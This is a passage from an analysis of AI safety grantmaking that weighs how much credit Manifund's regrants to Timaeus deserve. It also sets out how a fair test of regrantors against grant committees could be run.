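Richardson thought Timaeus would probably have got its other funding without the regrants, but that they let it start several months sooner and made it more secure. Jesse Hoogland, its founder, gave the regrants more credit. He was "pretty sure" that they played a significant role in winning later money, because other funders could see who was backing the work. Manifund (2025) also thought that public comments by two of the regrantors had probably helped Timaeus with SFF.

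If the main benefit was speed, the grant should get credit for the delay it prevented. Suppose it moved $32 million worth of research forward by four months. If work loses 10% of its value for each year it is late, the speedup was worth about $1 million, or seven times the $143,000. If AI is moving so fast that work loses a third of its value in a year, the speedup was worth about $4 million. Manifund leans toward the higher end, citing a forecast that the leading AI company will be only three months ahead of its rivals when it fully automates AI research. If the $32 million is right, the grant was very good either way, but neither figure covers the cost of the whole program.

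#### Who gets the credit

Manifund says the first donation can matter far more than later ones, but its calculation counts a regrantor's dollar in August the same as an SFF dollar a few months later. This gives SFF too much credit if the regrants made its grant possible, and the regrantors too much if SFF would have given the money anyway.

Others could claim some of the credit too. Evan Hubinger, who gave the largest of the regrants, knew Hoogland from mentoring him at MATS, which the LTFF had also funded. If the LTFF, MATS, Manifund and SFF each claimed everything that wouldn't have happened without them, their claims could add up to several times the value of Timaeus.

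The grant is also an odd example of the advantages of deciding alone, since four regrantors funded it. Chen remembers a "regrantor game of chicken" over Timaeus and Apollo, in which everyone thought the projects were obviously good but nobody was sure whose budget should pay. A committee would probably have given such a project a high average score. Regranting may still have been faster, but the Timaeus grant isn't evidence that regrantors find projects a committee would reject.

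#### Choosing the winner afterwards

By July 2026, Manifund's regrantors had backed 201 projects. If each project had an independent 0.5% chance of becoming as big as Timaeus, regardless of who chose it, the chance of at least one such success would be 63%. A program whose regrantors had no special skill could therefore easily have funded a success like Timaeus.

Manifund's reply that a few hits can justify the whole program is arithmetically correct. If one grant did more than $5.2 million worth of good and the others did no harm overall, the program was worth its cost, even if Manifund identified that grant only in hindsight. But the estimate for the project that looks best out of 201 needs more checking than the rest, because the highest estimate is especially likely to be too high (the optimizer's curse).

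A donor also can't tell from the reply what the next $5 million will achieve. It would help to know whether the same people keep finding good projects. Hubinger and Marcus Abramovitch, another regrantor, each took part in three of the six top hits. That could be a sign of skill, or they may have backed more projects than others did. Comparing their successes with all their other grants would help to tell which.

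### What a fair comparison would need

None of these reviews can show whether committees or individuals make better grant decisions, since they cover different projects and measure success differently. Some grantees also received money from both kinds of funder. Neuronpedia, for example, got a grant from the LTFF after Manifund's regrantors had funded it.

A fair test would give the same applications, say 200, to a committee of three and to a group of regrantors who each decide alone. Both would have equal budgets, and the funder would record every decision before anyone discussed the applications. The two groups might agree on 160. Only the other 40 could show which method chooses better, and the funder could fund 20 of them, chosen by lottery, for $700,000 at $35,000 each. The 20 left unfunded would be just as promising on average, so comparing the two sets would show what a grant changes.

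Someone would then have to follow up on every applicant, including those both methods rejected. Otherwise, if a method turned down a future Timaeus, the mistake would never be counted. The people judging the results shouldn't know who chose a project or whether it was funded. This would be hard in a small field where regrants are public, though judges could work from summaries with names and funders removed.

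The LTFF could answer part of the question much more cheaply from its old records. It considered about 1,700 applications in the two periods for which it published counts between March 2022 and March 2024, and its funding threshold changed several times. Following up on applicants who had similar scores before and after a change would show how much difference the money made, as long as the managers hadn't started scoring more generously or harshly. The records could also show whether projects with one enthusiastic supporter did better than projects that everyone mildly liked.

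Sending the same applications to both methods would not test how well regrantors find people who never apply, which Manifund considers a main strength of regranting. To include that, a donor could divide money at random between a committee and a group of regrantors, let each look for its own projects, and compare everything they funded. But big successes are rare. If 1% of one method's grants are big successes and 2% of the other's are, and each method makes 150 grants, there is about a one in three chance that the better method won't have more of them. The donor would need many more grants, or would have to count results that are more common, such as whether a grantee finished the project or was still working in the field two years later.

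SFF has already run something close to the first test. In 2025, its real evaluators and a simulated one that followed the average opinion chose from the same pool of applications. The evaluators had discussed the applications, so their choices weren't independent, and most applicants were organizations, not beginners asking for stipends. But anyone could use the public list in 2027 or 2028 to check whether the projects that the average favored had done better than those that depended on a few supporters.
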